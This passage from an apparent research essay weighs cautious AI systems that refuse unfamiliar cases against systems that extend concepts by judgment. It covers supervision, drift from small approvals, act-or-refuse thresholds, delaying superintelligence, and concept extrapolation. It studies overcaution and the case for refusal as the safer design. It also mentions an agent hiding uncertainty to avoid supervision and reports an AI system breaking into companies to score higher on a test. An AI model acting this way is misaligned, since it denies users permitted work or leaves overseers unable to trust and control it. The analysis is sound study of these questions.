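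Yudkowsky mostly accepted this, but he doubted that the predictions would be reliable when they mattered most. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI system can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" for each. The system then predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. This is reasonable given what it has seen, but obviously wrong to the human. Yudkowsky thought humans should stay involved because of such cases. These cases also matter for any attempt to save the supervisor's time, because a system that predicts its own approvals is widening its boundary without supervision.

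### Plaut's case for asking only when needed

In his research agenda, Plaut proposes "agent-requested supervision", in which a system notices when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, asks for help, and does something safe until help arrives. One person might then supervise many systems. Plaut rejects constant supervision because people can't watch every action of a growing number of systems, and may be too slow to stop a bad action. An AI supervisor would be faster but could itself generalise wrongly.

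He uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to explain why an agent can't always find out for itself. One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent doesn't know which is which, and trying one to find out may be irreversible. A mentor who demonstrates the right action removes the need to guess. Plaut and his colleagues have proved that an agent with a mentor can come close to the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even when mistakes are permanent.

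Their proof assumes what they call local generalization, meaning that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, but less reliably as the similarity falls. The burrito cycle relies on the same assumption, since approval of one corn tortilla was taken to cover others like it. The assumption can fail depending on how situations are described. Plaut gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped above 3 mm, a system that compared spots by size alone would treat a dangerous case as familiar. A better description would make the two spots count as very different, but a person or a learning process has to find it. The proof also requires the agent to measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut considers unrealistic.

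His group's experiments with the video game CoinRun give a reason to take that limitation seriously. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent call on an expert and tested several rules for when it should. Some sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than calling at random at the start of a level. One of the two best rules gave the agent a fixed chance of calling at every step, so it was more likely to have called the longer it had spent on a level. Plaut notes that this worked only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. An agent that doesn't notice anything unfamiliar never starts the cycle of asking and widening.

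Plaut accepts that an agent with the wrong goals might also hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. He offers his approach as part of training rather than as a way to catch such an agent later. The aim is to build an agent that is unsure of its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask.

### When many small approvals add up

Gradual widening can go wrong even if the system asks honestly and the supervisor always answers. Suppose each new burrito contains 2 per cent more of a tasteless preservative than the last. The supervisor sees almost no difference and approves each one. After 100 approvals the dose is about 7 times the original, and after 200 it is more than 50 times. The supervisor would have refused that dose if the system had proposed it on the first day. In general, if the supervisor approves anything within a distance *d* of an approved case, *n* approvals can take the system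 a distance *nd* from its original examples, however small *d* is.

This drift depends on how the supervisor judges. If she knows that ten times the original dose is dangerous and measures each burrito against that limit, she will stop the sequence at the 117th increase. If she only compares each burrito with the last one, she may never stop it. Even if her standard stays fixed, her mistakes can move the boundary. If she wrongly approves 5 per cent of the burritos just beyond her limit, the chance that she has approved at least one is just over half after 14 such variants. The system then has a positive example on the wrong side of the limit, and can start proposing burritos that are further past it.

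In the comments on *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky raised a related worry about systems that predict their supervisor's answers. Even if a human would make an important objection at least once in every 100 rounds, the most likely prediction for any single round is that the human won't object. A system that always chose the most likely answer would never predict the objection, and Yudkowsky feared a gradual decline over a million such rounds. If the system instead sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, it would predict objections about as often as it should, but perhaps in the wrong rounds.

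A case that nobody would have approved at the start may be acceptable now, because people may have learned in the meantime that the preservative is safe. A fairer test is whether someone who has today's knowledge but did not follow the intermediate steps would approve the latest burrito. The system could apply this test with little extra work. After every 20 approvals, say, it could show the original recipe and the current one side by side to a reviewer who has seen none in between. If the reviewer objects, the system withdraws the approvals that led to the current recipe. This should catch drift that comes from comparing each case with the last, but not dangers that neither the original reviewer nor the new one can see.

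Another remedy is to measure novelty from the original examples instead of the latest approval. Plaut describes an algorithm, designed with Sarah Liaw for agents without a mentor, that explores only within a certain distance of a fixed, fully familiar point and always abstains beyond it. A run of small successes therefore can't extend its range step by step. But coverage stops growing at that limit, and if the world moves beyond it, the critics' argument applies again. A designer could let the limit move, but only after a much fuller review than a single approval receives.

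The precedent guarantee in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* offers some protection too. The event "the dose exceeds ten times the original" has never happened and is simple to compute. With β high enough, the agent probably won't be the first to cause it, however small its steps. But the mentor still could, and a mentor who used slightly more preservative every week would remove the guarantee for one dose after another.

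Designers can also penalise a system for departing from a trusted policy, but this penalty may be weakest where drift is most dangerous. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) examines the penalty that developers of leading language models use to keep a model close to a base model trained only to predict. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor has little evidence about what a trusted person would do, so it gives some probability even to actions that the person would never take, and the penalty for those actions is small. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", under which a system would avoid any action that the trusted person might, as far as it could tell, decline to take. The system would drift less, but it would have to stop or ask more often in the situations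 where its predictions are least certain.

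## The reply that lost value is the smaller risk

Defenders who accept that a cautious system may refuse almost everything, even with a supervisor, think refusal is usually the less harmful mistake. People can often take up a refused opportunity later, but they can't undo a catastrophe caused by extending a concept to a case it doesn't fit. If an AI system declines to release gene-edited mosquitoes in May because it doubts that they count as "harmless", it can still release them in June, but nobody can recall them once they are released.

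### How sure a system should be before it acts

Suppose that applying a concept correctly to a new case is worth 1, applying it wrongly costs *L*, and refusing is worth 0. If *p* is the system's chance of being right, acting is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is above zero only when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

If the harm from a bad burrito is nine times the benefit of a good one, the system should make a burrito only when it is more than 90 per cent sure the burrito will be good. If the harm is 999 times the benefit, it needs to be more than 99.9 per cent sure.

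*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for testing AI models. A model would get one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know", and would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, where *t* is the confidence it should have before answering. If *t* is 90 per cent, the penalty is nine points. Most existing tests have no such penalty. Of the ten popular tests the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth may give some. On those nine, *L* is effectively zero, so a model does best by always guessing. Developers who tune their models to such tests train them to do the opposite of what this reply recommends.

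Novelty matters because it lowers *p*. The clearest case is a fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that if a fifth of a model's training examples are facts that appear only once, roughly a fifth or more of its answers about such facts will be wrong, provided its confidence matches its accuracy and it never learns to abstain. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears often in their training data. A concept like "burrito" has more of a pattern than birthdays, so a learner should handle new cases better, but it will still be less sure of them than of familiar ones.

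The table applies the rule to four burritos, with made-up chances of being right.

| Burrito | Chance of being right | *L* = 9 | *L* = 99 | *L* = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 99.95% | make | make | make |
| Corn tortilla | 99.5% | make | make | refuse |
| Unfamiliar sauce | 95% | make | refuse | refuse |
| New preservative | 80% | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Suppose that tastes change until the usual recipe makes up only 5 per cent of orders, corn tortillas 15 per cent, and the other two 40 per cent each. With *L* at 999, the system fills 5 per cent of orders and earns an average of 0.025 per order. It is practically useless, as the critics predict, but filling every order would lose about 100 per order. Refusing nearly everything is therefore the correct policy, and loosening the boundary to raise coverage would make things worse. With *L* at 9, the same rule fills 60 per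 cent of orders and earns 0.39 per order.

So a great deal depends on *L*, the average loss over all the ways of being wrong. Most mistakes about burritos only spoil a lunch. But if 99 mistakes in 100 each lose 1 unit of value and the other loses 100,000, the average loss is about 1,000, almost all of it from the rare disaster. If a mistake stops all the system's later work, the loss also includes the value of that work. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that the right penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users, and suggests stating a threshold in each question. A conservative system would likewise need different values of *L* for questions about burritos and questions about mosquitoes.

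A high threshold is also hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that a system gets a certain kind of case right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, its owners would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and a new kind of case has no such record. Defenders of the rule can treat this as another reason to refuse, but critics can fairly answer that, when *L* is high, the rule forbids almost anything new, including things that are safe.

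### What waiting is worth

The rule so far leaves out the option to decide a case later. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for what people gain by postponing an irreversible decision until they know more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that could be cleared for farming. Preserving the forest permanently is worth 320 if it contains valuable genetic material and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way.

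Suppose the odds are even. Preserving the forest permanently is worth 190 on average. Waiting is worth 230, because the owner can keep the forest if the news is good and clear it if it is bad. Clearing it immediately for 210 would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test because it beats permanent preservation, but it would still be worse than waiting.

The same reasoning changes the threshold for an AI system. Suppose that waiting will reveal for certain whether an extension is correct, and let *s* be the chance that the opportunity still exists by then. Waiting is worth *sp*, since the system will act only if the extension turns out to be correct. Acting now is better only when

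*p* > *L* / (1 + *L* − *s*).

With *L* at 9, the threshold is 90 per cent if the opportunity is certain to expire, 94.7 per cent if it has an even chance of lasting, and 98.9 per cent if it has a nine in ten chance. If the opportunity is certain to last and waiting costs nothing, the system should wait unless it has no doubt. If waiting brings no information, or if refusal is permanent, the original rule applies. The OECD chapter adds a case in which waiting does damage. Postponing controls on greenhouse gases avoids spending that may prove unnecessary, but the planet warms in the meantime.

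The case for waiting depends partly on where new information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that the original argument for postponement assumed that information would arrive with time, whatever anyone decided. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also assume that society learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only by using a technology, so they learn nothing by delaying.

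Gans's two-period model can be put in the same terms. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period but, if harmful, also does damage of 10, for a net loss of 9. Suppose too that the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. If people can abandon a harmful technology, they should adopt it fully once they are about 83 per cent sure it is safe, because they can learn from the first period and stop. (The formula printed in Gans's draft has a sign error, so this figure is calculated from the underlying payoffs.) If they can't abandon it, they should adopt it fully at once only when they are at least 94.5 per cent sure. At 90 per cent they should adopt it halfway, which resembles a trial on some customers before serving the rest.

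A conservative system with a good supervisor is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, because it can ask a question without acting. The argument for waiting is weaker for a system with nobody to ask, which is closer to Gans's assumption. But Gans mainly has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. People survive these harms and can learn from them, but nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone, however quickly it revealed the truth.

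### Delay against extinction

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made this comparison on the largest scale in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimated what humanity loses for every moment it delays settling the nearby universe. He took the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10^13 stars. If each star could power computers that perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating one human mind takes 10^17, then humanity would lose about 10^38 potential lives per century of delay, or 10^29 per second. Even counting only biological humans, with 10 billion living around each star, he put the loss at more than 10^13 lives per second.

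Bostrom concluded from these figures that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. *Existential risk* means the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. His title referred to the loss from delay, but people now often use it for the loss from extinction, as the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Astronomical waste* explains.

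The figure of 10 million years depends on several views about value. Future lives must be worth living, their value must add up, their absence must count as a loss even though nobody exists to miss them, and a life must not count for less because it comes later. Bostrom argued that his conclusion would still hold if we relaxed some of these views, and even with some discounting of the future. But it doesn't hold with much discounting at a constant rate. At 1 per cent a year, raising the chance of survival from 90 to 91 per cent justifies a delay of only about 1.1 years.

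Bostrom also noted that people who care only about those already alive have a reason to hurry, because the living may die of old age before the benefits arrive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this view to AI far more capable than humans. About 170,000 people die every day, and the paper compares building such an AI to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. If people now have 40 years left on average and a successful launch would give them 1,400, then launching at once gives a higher life expectancy than never launching, unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds 97.1 per cent.

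This is the act-or-refuse rule with a very small *L*. Success gains 1,360 years and failure loses 40, so *L* is about 0.03 and the threshold is just under 3 per cent. The threshold is so low mainly because refusal in this comparison is permanent. Even by the values of *Astronomical Waste*, never launching would give up most of the future, so a small chance of success would be worth taking.

When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safety research, the answers change a great deal. These are some of the delays from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that maximize existing people's life expectancy.

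| Yearly fall in risk, as a share of what remains | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 95% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch | launch | launch | launch |
| 10% | launch | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

If the risk starts at 20 per cent, Bostrom's formula favours waiting only while each year of delay lowers the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points. On the values of his earlier essay, a one-point reduction justified a delay of 10 million years. Most of the disagreement about how much delay is justified therefore comes from whether people who don't yet exist count. Both sides can use a point supported by the first row, that waiting has no value if nobody learns anything in the meantime, even at a 95 per cent risk.

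His model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, so that they have 40 years left on average. But 170,000 deaths a day is less than 1 per cent of the world's population per year. The rate would rise as today's population aged, but fewer people would die in the first few years of delay than the model assumes, and many of the best delays would be longer.

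In a more detailed version, Bostrom supposes that safety research goes fastest just after a sufficiently capable AI exists, when researchers can study the actual system. He then recommends reaching that point quickly and pausing there for months or a few years. In another version, researchers keep working on the system and testing it until the results are good enough to launch it. This resembles a conservative system that widens its boundary as evidence arrives.

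In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that existing people care about their children's future and humanity's survival, which a count of their own life-years leaves out. The critic added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as the whole truth but thinks it may be one part of a better one. He also says that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy. The criticism is fair against anyone who cites the 97 per cent as an acceptable risk. It is weaker against the point that delay has victims, which is true on any view that gives weight to people now alive.

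### Emergencies

Many refusals have victims, so they shouldn't be valued at zero. If a correct action is worth 1, a mistake is worth −*L* and refusing is worth *r*, a system should act when its chance of being right is above (*L* + *r*)/(1 + *L*). Suppose *L* is 9 and the system must decide whether a drug suits a patient. If waiting does no harm, *r* is 0 and the system needs to be 90 per cent sure. If the patient is getting worse and *r* is −5, it should act when it is more than 40 per cent sure. If *r* is −9, refusing is as bad as a mistake, and it should act on any chance that the drug is suitable.

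Defenders can accept this without giving up their rule. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, Chow showed in 1970 that a classifier should abstain when its expected loss from answering exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining, which need not be zero. Kalai and Kanade also count a fixed loss for each refusal in a bound for learners that meet unfamiliar inputs. However, the loss has to depend on when the system hands over, since a late handover can do harm that an early one would not.

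The weak point is that the system, or somebody else, has to recognise the emergency. If urgency lowers the threshold from 90 to 40 per cent, anyone who wants the system to act has a reason to describe the case as urgent. A safer arrangement would let only a trusted person declare an emergency, but that person may not be there when one happens.

### Replacement by a less cautious rival

People who get no help from a cautious system may turn to a less cautious one. Refusing then only passes the decision to that other system, and may leave everybody worse off.

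How much this matters depends on whether the rival is worse at the task. Suppose each refusal has a chance *k* of sending the case to a rival that always acts. If the rival is right as often as the cautious system would be, refusing is worth *k* times as much as acting. When acting has a negative expected value, refusing still loses less, so competition reduces the benefit of refusing but doesn't move the threshold. If the rival is right only half the time and *L* is 9, it loses 4 per case on average. With *k* at one half, refusing is then worth −2, and the cautious system should act when it is more than 70 per cent sure.

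So the objection holds only if some rival is both likely to take over and noticeably worse. Such rivals may well exist. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. A company that keeps the profits and shares the harm with everyone else would have an even lower *L*.

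Events in 2026 suggest how strong the pressure is among AI developers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its training after an AI system broke into other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

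Rivals therefore do not always race ahead when one of them slows down, but these pauses were short. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Bostrom likewise argues that when a leader pauses alone, the pause loses its purpose once a competitor catches up.

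Short waits may also gain little time. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted, by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Waiting would therefore slow a company down less than it might fear, but supporters might be disappointed by how little time it adds for safety research.

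Amodei argues against a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause now and negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. On this view, competition is a reason to change *k* by agreement before anyone lowers the threshold.

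All of this concerns companies that delay whole models. A deployed assistant that refuses a request faces quicker competition, because its user can open another assistant in a minute. But losing one burrito order to a careless rival does much less harm than losing a race to build superintelligence.

### Refusing forever

A system that never widens its boundary loses the main advantage defenders claim for refusal, that the opportunity remains. *Astronomical Waste* gives critics a strong argument, because Bostrom does not limit existential risk to extinction. If people entrusted their most important decisions to systems that refused forever, and could not replace those systems, this would be an existential catastrophe.

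Defenders can reply that nobody needs to choose permanent refusal, since people can reconsider as they learn more. Bostrom's later work explains why they might not. When the launch date arrives, people may think "not today" and put it off, then do the same at the next date. A temporary ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The reply therefore works best with a process for ending refusals, such as a review date and a statement of what evidence would be enough.

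### Evidence that would favour one side

People can measure *L* for everyday tasks. A company could record the damage from each wrong extension, including those it caught in time, and look closely at the worst few. If the worst mistake in several thousand led only to a refund, the critics would be right about that task and the boundary should be looser. Disasters that have never happened leave no records, so the estimate of *L* for them has to come from an argument about what a system could do with the access it has.

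To judge reversibility, people would need to know how long they take to notice a mistake and whether they can still correct it by then. They would also need to know how many refused opportunities remain open when an answer arrives. A search for a new medicine can usually wait a week, but the treatment of a stroke cannot. Quick correction favours acting, and lasting opportunities favour refusing. When a task has both, the choice depends on the size of *L*.

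A company could gather evidence about competition by following up a random sample of the requests its system has refused, to see what people did next. They may drop the request, wait for a supervisor, or take it to another system, which may or may not make more mistakes. If most of them wait, zero is a reasonable value for refusing. If most go straight to a system that is wrong half of the time, refusing is worth little more than letting that system decide.

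## The alternative of extending concepts by judgment

Some researchers think that both replies rely too much on refusal. A capable system will constantly meet unfamiliar cases, they argue, so it has to learn to extend concepts well. *Beyond the human training distribution* imagines an AI system that runs a company and has learned from examples of decisions that raised or lowered the share price. The system has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the shareholders' meeting. As the system planned, the public objects, the government bans further production and the company closes, but the shareholders now own the only such bears in existence, which bring them status and are excellent companions.

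A conservative system would never start such a project, so the example does not count against refusal. The post's other example is harder to avoid. Suppose the system runs an ordinary company and can foresee that one job applicant will spend her salary on making these bears. It could hire someone else at a higher cost. Whether it should depends on how bad the bears are, and hiring her without considering them is also a decision about them. A conservative planner could reply that employers have never investigated how their staff spend their wages, but people accepted that practice when employers could not foresee the results.

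The post argues that humans usually manage to extend their values to new cases without disaster, although their verdict may depend on which analogy they think of first. On AXRP, Armstrong gave the example of "all men are created equal", which people eventually extended to votes for women, though its writers hadn't intended that. But the human record may be a poor guide to what a powerful AI system would do, because most people have little power and others often stop their bad extensions before much damage is done.

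### Why definitions run out

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in *Verifiability* (1945) that most empirical concepts have an *open texture*, meaning that however carefully people define a word, a case may turn up that the definition does not cover. Chemists could define gold by a list of tests and then find a substance that passes them all but gives off an unknown kind of radiation. Waismann distinguished open texture from the vagueness of a word like "pink", where people already disagree about some shades. They can use "gold" without such disagreement until the strange substance appears. Chemists could then add a test for radiation, but they can't anticipate every such case.

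The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied this idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park has a settled core, which includes ordinary cars, and an unsettled margin, which may include roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart argued that lawmakers can't get rid of the margin because they can't foresee every combination of facts, and so haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The lawmakers who banned vehicles from the park had decided that peace and quiet mattered more than the convenience of drivers, but not whether it mattered more than the pleasure of children with toy cars.

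Hart's second reason is a problem for both approaches. A conservative system that asks its supervisor about the toy car may find that the supervisor has no answer ready and has to come up with one. A system that extends the rule by itself can't rely only on what the rule's writers meant, because they had not considered the question, so it has to make part of the decision for them.

### An aeroplane under a motor-vehicle law

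The US Supreme Court faced such a case in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). A trial court had convicted McBoyle of transporting an aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, knowing that it was stolen. The National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919 covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane propels itself and doesn't run on rails, so the Court had to decide whether it was a "vehicle".

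Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, reversed the conviction. He accepted that "vehicle" could include aircraft, as it had in a 1922 tariff law. But in everyday speech the word suggested something that moves on land, as did the other items on the list. Aeroplanes were well known in 1919, yet nobody had mentioned them in the reports or debates in Congress. Holmes held that a court should not extend the law just because the same policy seemed to apply, or because Congress would probably have chosen broader words if it had thought of aircraft. He reasoned that people should have fair warning, in language they understand, of what the law will punish.

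The U.S. Congress (1945) added aircraft to the act in an amendment approved on 24 September, fourteen and a half years after the ruling. The legislative history in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motor Vehicle And Aircraft Theft* lists this as the first change.

The Court's refusal to stretch "vehicle" had advantages. McBoyle did not go to prison for conduct that the law had not clearly prohibited, and Congress, which had the authority to extend the law, eventually did so. Its amendment was more thorough than a broader reading of "vehicle" could have been, because it covers any contrivance for flight "now known or hereafter invented", including machines that nobody had yet built. The disadvantage was that for fourteen and a half years the act did not reach anyone who flew a stolen aeroplane across a state line, although state theft laws still applied and limited the damage.

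Holmes needed a good deal of judgment to draw the line narrowly. On a broad reading of "vehicle", the definition covered the aeroplane, and he excluded it by weighing ordinary usage, the rest of the list and the wording of other laws. A conservative AI system would also have to decide which resemblances matter. His main reason for caution was particular to criminal law, where wrongly extending a term can send someone to prison. A system that sorts museum exhibits into vehicles and other machines has no such reason to leave the aeroplane out.

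### Finding the candidates

Armstrong calls his approach *concept extrapolation*. The system first detects that features that used to occur together no longer do. It then generates candidate extensions of the concept and chooses between them, asks a human, or combines them.

In Armstrong's example, the smiling faces carry the word "happy", so a rule about expressions and a rule about text fit the labels equally well. The two rules give different answers for an unsmiling face with "happy" written on it. An ordinary classifier has only one of the rules by then, often the one that was easier to learn, and keeps applying it. Armstrong wants the system to produce both, since the designer might have wanted to recognise emotions or to read words.

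He uses an even simpler example to explain where the candidates come from. Each image contains two handwritten digits, one above the other. In the training data, a zero above a zero is labeled "zero" and a one above a one is labeled "one". If the system treats each digit as a single feature, exactly four rules fit these labels.

| Top, bottom | Label | Top digit decides | Bottom digit decides | "One" only if both are ones | "One" if either is a one |
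|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | zero | zero | zero | zero | zero |
| 1, 1 | one | one | one | one | one |
| 0, 1 | none | zero | one | zero | one |
| 1, 0 | none | one | zero | zero | one |

A conservative learner that answers only when all four rules agree would decline both mixed images.

People see two features in these images, but a computer could use hundreds, because every curve of every digit also predicts the label. Suppose it treats the left and right halves of each digit as separate features. The four halves can then form 16 combinations of zeros and ones. The labels cover only two of these, so 16,384 rules fit. Armstrong argues that new images help narrow this down even if nobody labels them. If the system sees many images of a zero above a one, it should separate the top digit from the bottom one. If it sees digits whose halves don't match, it should separate the halves. It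 can ignore distinctions between features that always occur together. So the unfamiliar images that a conservative learner would refuse to classify also contain information about which questions are worth asking.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, state the problem more precisely. The system has labelled examples from one distribution, on which the labels always match the intended concept, and unlabelled examples from another. It must find a classifier that matches the intended concept on the second distribution. Since the labels may fit several concepts equally well, their algorithm, ACE, looks for a set of classifiers, one for each concept. With two classifiers, it works as follows:

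1. It trains both classifiers to fit the labelled examples.
2. It finds the unlabelled examples on which the two are most likely to disagree.
3. It trains them to disagree more confidently about those examples, while still fitting the labels.
4. It repeats this with a growing number of examples, up to a share that the designer sets.

That share should be no higher than the *mix rate*, the share of new cases on which the concepts differ. If the designer sets a higher share, the algorithm forces the classifiers to disagree about cases on which the concepts agree.

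### Tests on images and in a game

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six image and text datasets in which two concepts matched perfectly during training. They varied the mix rate from 10 to 100 per cent. With the share set at 10 per cent, ACE beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10 per cent but did worse as the rate rose. With the share set at 50 per cent, it beat them at mix rates of 50 per cent and above but did poorly below that. A designer therefore needs some idea of how often the concepts will differ. Daniels and colleagues suggest estimating this from the algorithm's own errors on data held back from training, but they describe their threshold for doing so as somewhat ad hoc.

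They also tested ACE on photographs of land birds and water birds, most of them against the matching background. A classifier trained in the ordinary way identified the type of bird correctly 84.7 per cent of the time, but only 51.1 per cent of the time on the hardest combination of bird and background. The better version of ACE raised these figures to 92.8 and 70.9 per cent. Its second classifier also identified the background correctly 90.7 per cent of the time, although nobody had labelled the backgrounds. An earlier method from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which also learns several candidates and then uses a few labels to choose one, did nearly as well on the birds but identified the background correctly only 72.9 per cent of the time.

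These tests involved two concepts the researchers already knew, and in the six-dataset comparison they used the true test labels to match each classifier to a concept. In practice, nobody may know what the candidate concepts should be. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may learn to disagree about unrelated features, and then neither is guaranteed to match the intended concept.

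The video game CoinRun, in which Plaut's agent ignored the moved coin, tests a system that has to act. That version of the game comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which also found that agents were less likely to learn the wrong goal if the coin's position varied more often in training. In their 2023 paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained an agent with the coin in its usual place, then let it explore 50 new levels with the coin in random places and no rewards. From what the agent saw, ACE produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another, a person chose the correct goal after looking at one image typical of each. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 further levels.

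| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| Has one human answer about the goal | 71.70% |

Combining the goals improved on ordinary training half as much as asking about them did. Asking also saved the supervisor time, because the single answer applied to every later level.

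Even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent that received real rewards on the new levels, so it is unclear how much better any agent could have done. Their agent also had to explore new levels before it could form the right candidates, and a surgical robot couldn't safely explore that way.

### Combining candidates without asking

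When nobody can answer, Armstrong suggests combining the candidates with diminishing returns, so that each extra unit of value under a candidate counts for less than the last. One way is to add up the logarithms of the candidates' values.

Suppose a system has learned from videos of happy people, and can't tell whether its users want happy people or more videos. It has a budget of 100, and each unit of money can either make one person happy or produce a thousand videos. If it adds up the two values directly, it spends everything on videos, because they are so cheap. If it adds their logarithms, the thousandfold difference in price becomes a constant that doesn't affect the choice. The total is then highest when the system spends 50 on each. More generally, if candidate *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and its value is proportional to the money spent on it, the system maximises

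Σ *w*ᵢ log *x*ᵢ

by giving each candidate a share of the budget equal to its share of the weight.

This prevents one cheap, mistaken candidate from getting everything. In the example, half the money still goes to people. But the other half may be wasted, and the waste grows with the number of candidates. If the money is split among twenty equally likely candidates, the correct one gets 5 per cent. A system that combines candidates in this way keeps acting when the world becomes unfamiliar, but it can still become less useful, for much the same reason as a conservative system does.

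The decline is smaller when one action can satisfy several candidates. For example, the agent in CoinRun could get the coin and then continue to the right-hand end. Armstrong says that even a goal of making paperclips is easy to combine with human flourishing, because the world has room for both.

### Candidates that rank a new case in opposite ways

Filan objected that some candidates end up with nothing in common. Suppose he wants a high bank balance. Under one candidate, he always wants it to be high, and under another, he wants it to be high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. Both fit everything he has done so far. Once the blockchain reaches that length, they rank all possible balances in opposite orders.

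Diminishing returns can make this worse, because they protect an absurd minority candidate as well as a sensible one. Suppose the balance *b* can be anything from 0 to 100, and the ordinary candidate values it at *b* while the absurd one values it at 100 − *b*. With equal weights, the plain average is 50 at every balance, so the system has no preference. The sum of the logarithms is highest at a balance of 50, which is not the best outcome under either candidate. If the ordinary candidate has 99 per cent of the weight, the plain average is highest at a balance of 100, while the weighted sum of the logarithms is highest at 99.

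Armstrong replied that combining candidates in this way was "more a placeholder than a full method", and agreed that it doesn't work for strictly opposed values. But he argued that a system could reject the strange candidate before combining anything. If Filan wanted his balance to fall at some point, his words or behaviour would probably show some sign of it. Without such a sign, the system should ignore the reversal, just as scientists ignore the theory that gravity will reverse next Tuesday.

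Armstrong added that arbitrary candidates tend to cancel out. For every candidate that reverses a value at a certain blockchain length, another doubles it. If the ordinary candidate assigns each extra dollar a value of 1, the other two assign −1 and 2, which average 0.5, so the system would still favor a higher balance. Filan asked what would lead the system to give these two equal weight. Armstrong compared this to the problem of induction, in which people also have to start with some view of what is likely. He would base that view partly on simplicity, but more on the fact that human values rarely reverse for no reason and that people say they don't want them to.

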